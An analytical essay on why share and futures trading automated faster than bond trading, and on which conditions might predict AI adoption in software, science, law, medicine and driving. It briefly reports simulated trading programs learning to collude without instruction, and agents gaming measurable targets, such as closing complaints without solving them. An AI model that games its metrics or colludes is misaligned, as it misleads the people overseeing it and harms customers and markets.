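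Meng and Chen measure the decay by a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value. They assume that without AI a signal loses about 1.2% of its value a month, giving a half-life of 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI to make forecasts, the model gives a half-life of 18 months. After three years, a signal would keep a quarter of its value instead of about 65%. If every institution uses AI, the model predicts that they all keep paying for it and none gains an advantage.

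Even the slower rate would make it very hard to test a strategy on live results. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio starts at 0.5 and halves every 58 months, the evidence that it works is strongest after about nine years, and even then it typically reaches less than half the level the usual test requires. After that, weaker recent results dilute the good early ones.

The 18-month figure comes from theory and simulation, not from measured returns. Meng and Chen also report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but this too comes from a simulation, adjusted to match patterns in real filings. Their assumption of 70% adoption looks high. ESMA cites an industry survey in which 54% of asset managers used AI in their strategies or research and only 14% considered it a key part of the investment process. Decay is slower in the model when adoption is lower.

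Market evidence suggests that crowding can be dangerous, though that evidence predates the current models. In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose investments by formula, cut similar positions at the same time and suffered extreme losses. The Bank of England is running simulations to test whether AI agents would "herd" in this way, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

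### Programs that learn not to compete

Learning programs might instead protect their profits by competing less. Suppose two trading programs both have information showing that a share priced at $20.00 is worth $20.12, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Program B buys 300 | Program B buys 400 |
|---|---|---|
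| **Program A buys 300** | A earns $18, B earns $18 | A earns $15, B earns $20 |
| **Program A buys 400** | A earns $20, B earns $15 | A earns $16, B earns $16 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the speed race, so competition should lead both programs to buy 400 shares. If both learned to buy 300, each would earn $2 more, but the price would stop at $20.06 instead of $20.08, further from the share's true value.

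Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found that trading programs can collude without being instructed to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they simulated a market in which programs learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs came to trade less aggressively than competitors would and earned more as a result.

The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When prices contained little noise, a program could tell from the price that another had bought too much, and it responded with a period of aggressive trading that cost them both money. The threat of this response kept both trading cautiously. When prices were noisier, a program that happened to lose money on a large trade often stopped making large trades, even though they were profitable on average. If all the programs made this mistake, they all earned more.

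This evidence comes from simulation and is supported by theory, but it does not show that programs collude in real markets. The simulated programs were simple and few, and they had a very long time to learn in a market whose rules never changed. In a real market, a group of cautious traders would also attract new competitors. Even if a regulator found such behaviour, it might struggle to act, because laws against price-fixing generally require proof of an agreement.

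## What made trading unusually easy to automate

The O'Reilly commentator argued that computers did not win at trading through speed alone, and that traders had been doing jobs "meant for computers, before computers were available". That describes share and futures trading well, but not bond trading. Bond traders also work with numbers and can measure their profits daily, yet people still arrange about half of American corporate bond trading without an electronic platform. Those two features alone therefore don't explain why share trading was automated sooner.

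### Seven conditions

The history of share and futures trading suggests seven conditions that may have made automation easier. Each comes with a question to ask about any other kind of work.

| Condition | Question | In share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Standard digital product | Can two strangers agree exactly what they are exchanging from a short electronic message? | A code, a price and a quantity describe the order. |
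| Fast payoff in money | Does a firm learn within days, in money, whether its decisions were good? | A market maker knows its profit every evening. |
| Winner takes all | Does a competitor with a tiny lead win the whole job? | At equal prices, the first order gets the trade. |
| Open entry | Can a new firm start without persuading customers to switch or rivals to let it in? | A start-up can post prices beside the largest banks. |
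| Cheap, contained failure | Can a firm try a method on a small scale, stop at once and bear most of the loss itself? | A program can begin with 100 shares. |
| Guaranteed access | Do rules oblige established firms to deal with newcomers? | Dealers had to display better prices from rival networks. |
| Little reorganisation | Can a firm adopt the technology without rebuilding its premises or changing other people's work? | A new trading firm needs programmers and servers. |

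Open entry and guaranteed access overlap, but a newcomer can sometimes get in without a rule, because an exchange wants its business.

### How far each market has gone

| Market | Electronic share of trading | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CME futures | almost all | since 2015 |
| American shares | 98% to 99% | 2020 |
| S&P 500 index options | 84% | early 2026 |
| Options on the VIX, an index of expected share volatility | 61% | early 2026 |
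| US government bonds (Treasuries) | 61% | October 2026 |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 53% | June 2026 |
| Investment-grade trades of $5 million or more | about 35% | end of 2025 |
| High-yield (riskier) corporate bonds | 34% | June 2026 |
| Municipal bonds | 18.7% | 2025 |

The options figures are the total minus the trading floor's share, which comes from Markets Media's *Cboe Reports Record Daily Proprietary Index Options Volume* (2026). The Treasuries figure comes from Jakubowski's *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (2026), and the two figures for ordinary corporate bond trading come from The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) covers the large trades, and Bond Case Briefs' *US Muni Market Expands, Automation Trails* (2026) covers municipal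 bonds, which American states and cities issue.

Differences of a few percentage points between estimates of electronic trading mean little. The consultancy Coalition Greenwich cut its estimate of the share of US Treasuries traded electronically in 2023 from 64% to 59% when better data became available, according to The DESK's *Smaller proportion of US Treasuries e-traded than previously estimated*.

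A trade can also be electronic without being automated. Clients usually buy bonds through a request for quote, in which they ask a few dealers on screen for a price and accept the best reply. The trade counts as electronic even if a person at each dealer typed the price. In October, 68% of Treasury trading between dealers and clients was electronic, a higher share than in the Treasury market as a whole, so the share among dealers must have been below average. Yet high-frequency firms are most active in trading among dealers.

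These firms accounted for about 20% of all Treasury trading when Justin Muzinich, then deputy Treasury secretary, gave a speech that Capital Markets in Africa reported. They were taking part in at least half of trading in American shares by 2009.

### The same bonds with and without open entry

MacKenzie's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) describes how big banks fought off high-frequency firms in some markets. MacKenzie, Hardie and two colleagues had examined the reasons in *Why Hasn’t High-Frequency Trading Swept the Board?* (2020), which used interviews with 321 people to compare shares with government bonds. In what they call a dealer-client market, dealers trade with clients and with one another, but clients, including even very large hedge funds, trade only with dealers.

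Treasuries are a good test because dealers trade the same bonds with one another and with their clients. From about 2000, dealers could trade with one another on two competing electronic order books, eSpeed and BrokerTec. High-frequency firms asked to join, and each platform had reason to accept them because it feared losing their business to the other. By the time the dealers realised how fast the newcomers were, it was too late to exclude them. Over about two months in 2015, eight of BrokerTec's ten most active users were high-frequency firms, which did 86% of those ten users' trading, or nearly $7 trillion. High-frequency firms won very little business from the dealers' clients.

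High-frequency firms got less far in Europe. In 2006 they approached MTS, the main platform where dealers trade eurozone government bonds. MTS had no strong rival that might admit them first, and its chief executive discussed the idea with the Financial Times before acting. Dealers threatened to stop using the platform. According to one interviewee, several senior executives at MTS lost their jobs over it. MacKenzie and colleagues found no high-frequency firm on any European interdealer market for government bonds.

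A measurable payoff was not enough to make a market automate. The clearest example is German bonds and the futures on them, called Bund futures. Traders can measure their profit as easily on the bonds as on the futures, and the prices of the two move closely together. Bund futures had moved almost entirely to screens by October 1998, and high-frequency firms now dominate European futures trading. But in 2015, more than 95% of trading in the bonds themselves still went through dealers.

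Dealers kept newcomers away from their clients. In the late 1980s a broker called RMJ began showing clients the prices at which dealers traded with one another. It lost almost all its business with dealers overnight and stopped within a week. In 2016 a start-up called Direct Match planned an order book on which clients could trade Treasuries with each other. For strangers to trade safely, it needed a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. Clearing house members had to have a net worth of at least $25 million, so Direct Match relied on a bank that was already a member. The bank withdrew about a week before the launch, citing conflicts of interest, and Direct Match never opened.

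Share trading in the United States had no such obstacle. After a reform in the 1970s, one clearing house handled trades from every market, so someone who bought a share on Island could sell it on Nasdaq. One interviewee's firm went from trading nothing on the New York Stock Exchange to 200 million shares a day within two weeks of connecting fully.

Governments also had reasons to protect bond dealers. Many governments appoint primary dealers, mostly large banks, which must bid at sales of new bonds. Banks can lose money doing this, and officials worried that they would give up the role if faster firms took their other profits. One dealer asked why an Italian official with €300 billion of bonds to sell each year would take that risk. A failure would have hurt taxpayers as well as the trading firms, so the condition that failures be contained was met less fully for government bonds than for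 shares.

### The same exchange with simple and complicated orders

Electronic firms can trade index options on Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, but customers still take complicated orders to its trading floor to get one price for the whole package, as they did with Eurodollar options at CME.

There are too many possible packages of options to keep a separate order book for each one. An index with 1,000 listed options has 499,500 possible pairs and about 41 billion possible sets of four. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Liao, 2025), a Cboe report, says that the trading floor brings out large offers that traders do not display on screen.

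The pandemic tested this when Cboe closed its floor in March 2020. Trading continued, but the exchange acknowledged that some customers had been unable to complete their riskiest and most complex orders, according to *Will US exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (May 2020). Floor trading has continued to attract investment. Cboe's *The State of the Options Industry* notes that a new options floor opened in Miami in 2025.

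Corporate bonds have a related problem. A large company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Just over 11,000 different bonds change hands in the United States on an average day, according to Coalition Greenwich, and many trade rarely.

The algorithms that work well for large share orders work poorly for securities that trade infrequently. Suppose a fund wants to sell $10 million of a share that trades $200 million a day. An algorithm limited to 5% of the volume finishes in one day. For $10 million of a bond that trades $2 million a day, the same algorithm needs 100 trading days, or nearly five months. The fund may do better to sell all the bonds to a dealer who will hold them until buyers appear.

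Large share orders can also go to electronic venues that match them privately. Cboe says BIDS, its venue for such orders, matched a record 155 million shares a day in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

Asking more dealers for a price does not necessarily help with a large bond trade. A dealer that beats many others has reason to fear that it misjudged the price, and every dealer asked learns what the customer wants to do. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a study of index credit default swaps, a form of insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. Customers in that study typically contacted only a few dealers.

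Trading in even a standard product may be hard to automate if the product rarely trades. When the US Treasury issues a new ten-year bond, trading in the previous one falls by more than 90%, although the two bonds are almost identical. In the early 2000s, dealers traded the newest bonds mostly on electronic order books and the older ones mostly through human brokers.

### Which conditions mattered most

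Standard products and open entry are the best-supported explanations. Every market in the table that became almost wholly electronic had a standard product that traded often, and high-frequency firms became dominant only where they could trade without a dealer's permission. Neither condition was enough alone. Treasuries are highly standard, but dealers kept control of the clients. Complicated orders stayed on Cboe's floor even though the exchange is open to electronic firms.

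Firms that bring the new technology have to be able to enter the market, even if new exchanges can't. Futures exchanges often own their clearing houses and can refuse to clear a rival's contracts, which makes it hard to start a competing exchange. But a high-frequency firm could join an existing exchange and compete from its first day. The threat of entry can also be enough, as when the Merc's Eurodollar traders moved to screens within months after European exchanges announced that they would compete.

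Rules that guaranteed access helped automate trading in American shares, but they were not necessary, since futures trading was automated without them. Such rules seem to matter most where established firms could otherwise hide prices or refuse to deal.

The winner-takes-all condition explains the race for speed better than it explains the original move to computers. In corporate bonds, the dealer with the best reply to a request for quote also wins the whole trade, even if its price is only slightly better, yet trading there did not automate quickly. Firms have also automated some trading without a race. Several high-frequency firms now send Treasury prices directly to individual dealers. One trader told MacKenzie and colleagues that if his firm took advantage of an outdated price from Goldman Sachs, Goldman would phone to complain and the two might amend the trade. Some of his firm's programs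 switch themselves off if they make too much money from a partner.

Automation spread faster where it required little reorganisation, but it also preserved more of the old system. Tradeweb, which a group of dealers launched in 1998, replaced a client's telephone calls to a few dealers with requests on a screen. It succeeded quickly because clients and dealers could keep working much as before, and the dealers kept their place between buyers and sellers. Share and futures exchanges changed far more, closing their floors and replacing most of the people who worked there. New trading firms avoided that upheaval because they had no floor staff or old habits, so part of the benefit attributed to easy reorganisation came from new firms being free to enter the market.

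The comparison is weaker evidence on whether fast payoffs and failures that do little harm made a difference, because most of these markets have both. Fast payoffs were clearly not enough for automation, but they may still have been necessary. Machine learning spread slowly in choosing investments, where luck can hide a manager's skill for years. This suggests that a clear payoff does matter.

### Whether the slower markets are only late

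One objection is that bond trading is being automated as share trading was, only later, and that the conditions affect only the timing. Large corporate bond trades are the best evidence for this. Barclays estimates, according to Bloomberg, that requests for quote and portfolio trades rose from 7% to about 35% of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more in a little under a decade. In a portfolio trade, a fund asks for one price on a list of bonds, so a dealer can offset the risk of a rarely traded bond with others on the list. This partly makes up for the lack of a standard product. Portfolio trades made up 13.8% of American corporate bond trading in June 2026.

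Corporate bonds now trade more regularly too. EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that the share of American investment-grade bonds with no trades in a given week fell from 30% in 2016 to 10% in 2025. Dealers have also become slightly less dominant. Trading between dealers and clients fell from 83.5% of corporate bond volume in 2017 to 75.2% in 2025, while the share on alternative trading systems rose from 2.4% to 6.9%, according to The DESK's *Half of US IG credit e-traded in July* (2025).

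Some of the tools that transformed share trading have only recently reached bonds. Tradeweb introduced dealers' execution algorithms for US Treasuries in 2025 and added two more banks' algorithms in March 2026 (Kirui, 2026, *Tradeweb Bets on Algo Trading Boom*). British investors got their first real-time view of prices across the UK bond market in June (Professional Adviser, 2026, *Investors to gain real-time view of UK bond market*).

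Progress has been uneven, however. The electronic share of Treasury trading fell by four percentage points in 2025, to 55%, before recovering this year. The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025* reports that Coalition Greenwich attributed the fall to more package trades, which are combinations of bonds, swaps and futures that people arrange by voice. In municipal bonds, the electronic share rose by 0.6 percentage points in 2025, and at that rate it would take another 52 years to reach 50%.

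Bonds may well catch up eventually, but a forecast of how fast a technology will spread has to account for the delay. Traders in London's short-term interest rate futures moved half their business to screens within about a month of LIFFE offering the choice, but 28 years after Tradeweb opened, nearly a third of Treasury trading between dealers and clients is still not electronic. Technology is also not the only cause of the recent changes in bond trading. Since the 2008 financial crisis, stricter capital rules have made banks less able or willing to hold large stocks of bonds, which gives clients a reason to look for other ways to trade.

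### The limits of comparing markets

The table has too few rows, nine, to separate the effects of seven conditions, especially since several tend to occur together. The comparisons within Treasuries and within index options are stronger because each holds more constant, but even in those comparisons, clients and dealers differ in more than their access to an order book.

Automation in one market also made it easier in the next, so the markets are not independent cases. High-frequency firms used the money and experience they had gained in shares to enter Treasuries. A new technology might spread more slowly where no related field had already been automated, even if the same conditions were met.

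People also created some of these conditions. Exchanges designed futures contracts to be standard, and the Merc made the E-mini small enough to attract private investors. Standardisation may therefore partly reflect how much people wanted to trade something quickly. In an earlier study, MacKenzie argued that the price signals high-frequency programs use to trade shares came from particular past conflicts, and so might have been different. He and his colleagues offer their explanation of the bond markets as a set of hypotheses.

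Comparing financial markets only with one another probably understates the importance of fast payoffs and contained failure, because even the slowest bond market has both. A trader there learns what a trade earned much sooner than most professionals learn whether their decisions were right, and her employer usually bears most of the loss if she was wrong.

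## Which uses of AI share trading's conditions, 2023 to 2026

How quickly payoffs arrive and how well failures are contained vary much more outside finance than among financial markets, so other kinds of work give a better test of whether these two conditions speed up automation. A doctor, for example, may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and the patient suffers if it did not.

### Eight kinds of work

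The table applies the seven conditions to eight kinds of work where people now use AI, starting with the one most like share trading.

| Work | Standard product | Fast payoff | Winner takes all | Open entry | Contained failure | Guaranteed access | Little reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak | strong |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | strong | partial | strong | strong | partial | weak | partial |
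| Software engineering | partial | partial | weak | partial | strong | weak | partial |
| AI research | partial | partial | partial | weak | partial | weak | strong |
| Customer support | partial | partial | weak | partial | partial | weak | partial |
| Driving | partial | partial | weak | weak | weak | weak | partial |
| Legal work | weak | weak | partial | weak | weak | weak | partial |
| Clinical medicine | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |

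These scores are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably change a dozen of the 56. Moving medicine above advertising would take many more changes.

Online advertising resembles share trading because programs bid for space on a web page in a fraction of a second and the winner gets it. An advertiser can start with a small budget and count the resulting sales within days. But programs were running these auctions long before 2023, so advertising is weak evidence of how fast AI enters work that people still do by hand.

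A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A working attack on a test copy proves that the flaw exists. Companies that offer rewards usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. The benefit to the company is less clear, because the attack it avoids never happens.

Failures in software engineering are fairly easy to contain because engineers can test a change on a private copy and undo it. A test shows within seconds whether the code runs, but the company may need months to learn whether customers wanted the change. In law and medicine, newcomers need licences, results arrive late, and mistakes harm clients or patients.

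If the conditions matter, AI should take over work roughly in the order of the table.

### Reach, intensity and substitution

Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* distinguishes how many firms and workers adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. A third measure is substitution, or how much work people stop doing. The move of Eurodollar futures trading to screens was large by all three measures. Within a year, most of the volume left the pit and many brokers lost their income.

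*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey of firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. But 57% of adopters used it in three functions or fewer, and although 66% used it to help people with tasks, only 2% had reduced employment.

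Surveys of executives show wider adoption of AI but little sign of heavy use. arpitrage's *AI*, the notes for a finance course at New York University, cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

### Software engineering: fast adoption, little substitution

Coding agents are programs that can write, run and correct code after a developer describes a task. They came into common use in the first half of 2025. Robbes and Matricon (*Agentic Much?*, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, for traces of agents, such as a note naming one as co-author. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted agents.

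High-frequency trading took about ten years to reach half of American share trading. That figure isn't directly comparable with the share of GitHub projects that have adopted coding agents, because a project can count as an adopter even if an agent wrote very little of it. The Pragmatic Engineer reports data showing that 92% of individual developers already use AI coding tools every month, so that share can't rise much further.

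Public software activity has also risen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that, after agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages jumped to 23% on the main registry for Python and 123% on the one for Rust. It warns that these figures do not measure how much usable software people gained or establish that agents caused the increase. Claude Code accounts for 87% of the code changes that carry an AI tool's name, but this share may depend more on which tools add their names than on which ones developers use.

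*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, shows where the extra activity goes. The figures below compare developers' output with and without AI tools. The lines-of-code figure comes from AI as Normal Technology's account of the study.

| Stage | Output with AI, compared with 1.0 without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 8 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
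| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who used to make 100 commits and ten releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases. Between a commit and a release, developers review the changes and merge them into the project, as MIT Sloan explains, and people still do much of that work.

If coding takes a share *s* of an engineer's time and AI makes it instant, her output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. Studies from before coding agents put *s* between 9% and 61%, which gives a limit between 1.1 and 2.6. Narayanan puts the share at about a third, for a limit of 1.5. The measured 1.3 is within the range of limits from those studies, although counting releases doesn't measure any improvement in what each one contains.

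There is some weak evidence of substitution. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of American software engineers has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it otherwise would have. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer engineers than expected. Their method leaves out the self-employed, so part of the shortfall may be engineers who started businesses.

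New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Layoff notices don't count jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave, so these figures are poor evidence that AI has not affected jobs.

Longer-term employment figures suggest that the narrowest part of software work shrinks first. The United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and by 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, according to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*. Programmers mainly write code that others have specified, while developers also help decide what to build. Some of the change probably reflects new job titles. Software jobs overall have not declined as brokers' jobs did in Chicago's trading pits, where the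 electronic order book did almost everything a broker did.

### Training a model and convincing a buyer

A measurable payoff could speed up automation in two ways. It gives AI developers a training signal they can use to make a model more capable. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. A measurable payoff can also increase adoption by showing firms that the technology earns more than it costs.

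Profit did both jobs for market makers. A trading firm could use it to improve a program and to decide whether to run the program the next day. In other work the two often come apart:

| | Buyer sees the value quickly | Buyer sees the value slowly or never |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can mark the result** | market making, online advertising | mathematical proof, code that passes its tests |
| **A program cannot easily mark the result** | drafting an email, answering a casual question | legal strategy, most medical treatment |

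Evidence for the training signal is strong. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, AI can search for an answer and check it entirely on a computer. AI systems have settled long-standing open problems in both fields this year. Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI research. He thinks AI might soon make its successors much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure, but he expects much slower progress in creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

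A model can also learn without a measurable payoff. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests paying enough people to let a company record them at work, then training on the recordings. This would teach a model to imitate lawyers even though no program can score a legal strategy. It might not teach the model to outperform them.

There is much less evidence for proof of value. The most common use among adopters in the Census survey, at 52%, was sales and marketing, where firms can count customers and revenue. But strategy, whose payoff is among the hardest in business to measure, came second at 45%, ahead of information technology at 41%.

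A randomised trial of coding tools in 2025 also fits the idea poorly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, let some developers use AI and measured how long their tasks took. The developers thought the tools helped, but those using AI took about 20% longer, according to arpitrage. Later results were more favourable, but by then many developers refused to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. They had adopted the tools because they thought they helped, before any measurement supported that belief.

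An experiment on 515 fast-growing start-ups gives some support to the other side. Researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised production around AI, and those firms found 44% more uses for it than the rest did. Not knowing where AI would be useful had evidently held firms back. But the researchers gave them examples to copy rather than proof of profit, so the experiment is stronger evidence that information helps than that measurement does.

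### Chatbots and tractors

General chatbots are the clearest evidence that adoption can be fast without a measurable payoff. About 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT by mid-2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, though hardly any of these people measured what they gained.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer an explanation that compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They observe that early adoption clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check within seconds.

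Suppose a task takes a person an hour, AI does it in almost no time, and she has to redo the work whenever the AI gets it wrong. Her expected time is her checking time plus 60 minutes multiplied by the AI's error rate.

| Time to check | AI wrong 30% of the time | AI wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 63 minutes | 51 minutes |

If checking is quick, even a rather unreliable AI saves more than half her time. If checking is slow, the same AI adds three minutes to her task, and a much better one saves her only nine. A user can judge a draft email at a glance without knowing its value in money, while a legal filing may take nearly as long to check as to write.

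Chatbots also meet several of the other conditions. One person can start using them without an employer's permission, stop at any time and keep the rest of her routine. Their spread is therefore evidence that adoption doesn't require a measurable payoff, but not evidence against the whole list of conditions. Their user numbers are also weaker evidence of fast diffusion than they appear. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But a computer cost far more, and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

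Tractors are a counterexample in the other direction, because they spread slowly in some regions even though a farmer could easily count the acres he ploughed and the cost of fuel. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Early tractors suited a narrow range of jobs for which farmers already had matching equipment. A corn farmer who measured how poorly a tractor suited his crop would have had good reason to wait.

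### When checking becomes the slow part

Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 British and American scientists, found that nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

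If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test nine, its backlog grows by one a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and the laboratory still tests nine, the backlog grows by 11 a month. The laboratory gains only if it can choose better hypotheses to test. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) likewise reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery.

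OpenAI's data on ChatGPT suggest a similar division of work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

Google and OpenAI employees took part in these studies, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate. The developers in METR's study misjudged whether AI was helping them at all, so such estimates could be far off. The direction in which the bottleneck moved is more credible, because it also appears in the software data, which record what developers did.

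Trading had no comparable bottleneck. Once an exchange was electronic, a program could choose a trade, send the order and learn the result without waiting for a person. None of the seven conditions quite describes this. Mathematics is close to trading in this respect because software can check a formal proof, while biology usually needs an experiment. This difference within science may predict the speed of automation better than a general score for how measurable the work is.

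Firms could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its work. An independent checker that misses one in ten of those errors leaves serious errors in 1% of the work. A checker that resembles the agent and misses six in ten leaves them in 6%, even though the two checkers look equally good when tested separately on unrelated problems.

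Measures can also mislead when someone works to improve them. Catalini and colleagues describe agents that satisfy a measurable target without doing what people wanted. A support agent judged on closed complaints can close them without solving anything, and an advertising program can claim credit for customers who would have bought anyway. Snap's chief executive said AI wrote 65% of the company's new code, but that figure does not measure the code's quality. In a study of developers who agreed to share their records, only 44% of agent-written code survived into their commits. Code they accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone.

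Trading profit is harder to fake because the firm wants the money itself. But a daily profit can hide a risk that appears only in a crash, or it can come from misleading other traders, as Sarao's did.

### Support, medicine, law and driving

In customer support, a company can count how many problems its staff solve in an hour. One study found that AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive, and arpitrage reports that the least experienced workers gained most. This is unusually good evidence of value, but the tool advised employees, so a company cannot assume it could work alone.

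Narayanan explains why accuracy alone is a poor guide to that. Suppose an agent handles 70% of refund requests correctly. If it always succeeds on certain simple types of request, the company can give it those and leave the rest to staff. If its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check every request. In tests of models from three leading companies, he and his colleagues found that accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

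Radiology looks easier to automate than most of medicine because the scans are already digital. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. Their employment has grown instead, and Narayanan says they are adopting AI enthusiastically. He argues that cheaper and faster readings create more demand for them. He makes a similar argument about law, where AI has made lawsuits easier to file and so created work for lawyers.

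More demand may only postpone substitution. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which made branches cheaper to run and at first increased the number of bank tellers. But arpitrage notes that tellers were disrupted more completely after the iPhone. The evidence on translators is also mixed. The 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses to AI, while Narayanan's 2026 keynote described their employment as roughly stable.

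In law, how easy a task is to automate depends largely on how easily its results can be measured. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, sorting requests by area of law has clear right answers, while preparing a filing involves strategic choices on which good lawyers disagree. A law firm could therefore automate its sorting quickly and still employ nearly as many lawyers.

Driving has a clear measure of success, but the most important failures are rare. If human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of going that far without a fatal crash. Fund managers have the same difficulty telling a good model from a lucky one, but in driving a failed test can also kill someone.

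### High-frequency trading and retail banking

Convergence Analysis, a research institute, has used trading to forecast how AI will spread. Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng (2025), in *Decoding AI Diffusion*, group the factors that help or delay it into five categories, and compare high-frequency trading with retail banking:

| Category | High-frequency trading | Retail banking |
|---|---|---|
| Technological readiness | modern digital systems | old computer systems |
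| Workforce | many AI specialists | fewer specialists, cautious culture |
| Investment | heavy spending on AI | continuing spending on AI |
| Markets and competition | extreme competition | strong demand for personalised digital services |
| Regulation | possible demands to explain algorithms | heavy regulation |

They expect AI to quickly automate most of the remaining labour in high-frequency trading. In retail banking, they expect it to automate back-office tasks and assist staff who deal with customers, over a longer period.

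Evidence from banks broadly fits this pattern. Global Finance reports that more than 90% of banks have begun using AI, but an analyst who tracks them told the magazine, "Diffusion takes longer than people think." Baily and Kane (2025) found that banks had struggled to use AI productively. They expected no large gains across the sector until other banks caught up with JPMorgan Chase.

The comparison is weaker evidence of which factor matters, because high-frequency trading and retail banking differ in almost every category and any of them could explain the gap. High-frequency firms had also already automated much of their work, so a forecast that they will automate the rest is a safe one. The contrast within US Treasuries is more informative because the same bonds traded both among dealers on order books and between dealers and their clients.

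Digital readiness is not enough either. OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) reports that makers of transport equipment use digital technology intensively but have relatively low exposure to AI and file few AI patents. Hodak and colleagues also do not list the cost of checking AI's work as a factor, though it may matter more than the age of a bank's computers.

### Where the critics disagree

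If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like professional work, a measurable payoff would speed up the automation of individual tasks much more than of whole occupations. The software data fit this well so far. Narayanan adds that the slowest stage, in which firms reorganise around AI, has hardly begun even in software.

*Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but critical essay on their argument, offers several replies. AI might adapt to a job, so that firms would not have to reorganise around it. Developers can train some skills, including coding, without waiting for feedback from customers. And adventurous start-ups might take business from cautious firms. This happened in Chicago, where new trading firms displaced people who stayed in the pits. But in bond markets, established dealers kept equally capable firms away from their clients for years. Start-ups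 using AI would need the kind of freedom to enter law or medicine that new trading firms had in Chicago.

According to theahura, the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can eventually learn everything people can do. The answer may determine whether any jobs remain in the long run, but it does not determine how fast AI is adopted. For example, computers could match orders decades before Chicago's exchanges let them do it during the day.

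The remaining dispute is over whether people will keep checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will, partly because societies can choose to require it. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using work that nobody has properly checked. Knight Capital's accident shows that a firm can neglect such checks even when its own money is at risk.

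### What would count for or against

If trading's conditions really predict where AI spreads fastest, several differences should become visible by the end of 2028:

| Evidence | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by business function | sales and marketing moves at least 20 percentage points ahead of strategy | the gap stays near seven points or reverses |
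| Software releases | releases per developer at least double, as automated tests replace human review | commits keep rising while releases stay less than 50% above their old level |
| Work without human review | firms allow it much more often in advertising and software than in law and medicine | law and medicine allow it just as often |
| Employment | specialists in easily checked tasks lose work before other members of the same profession | losses bear no relation to how easily people can check the work |
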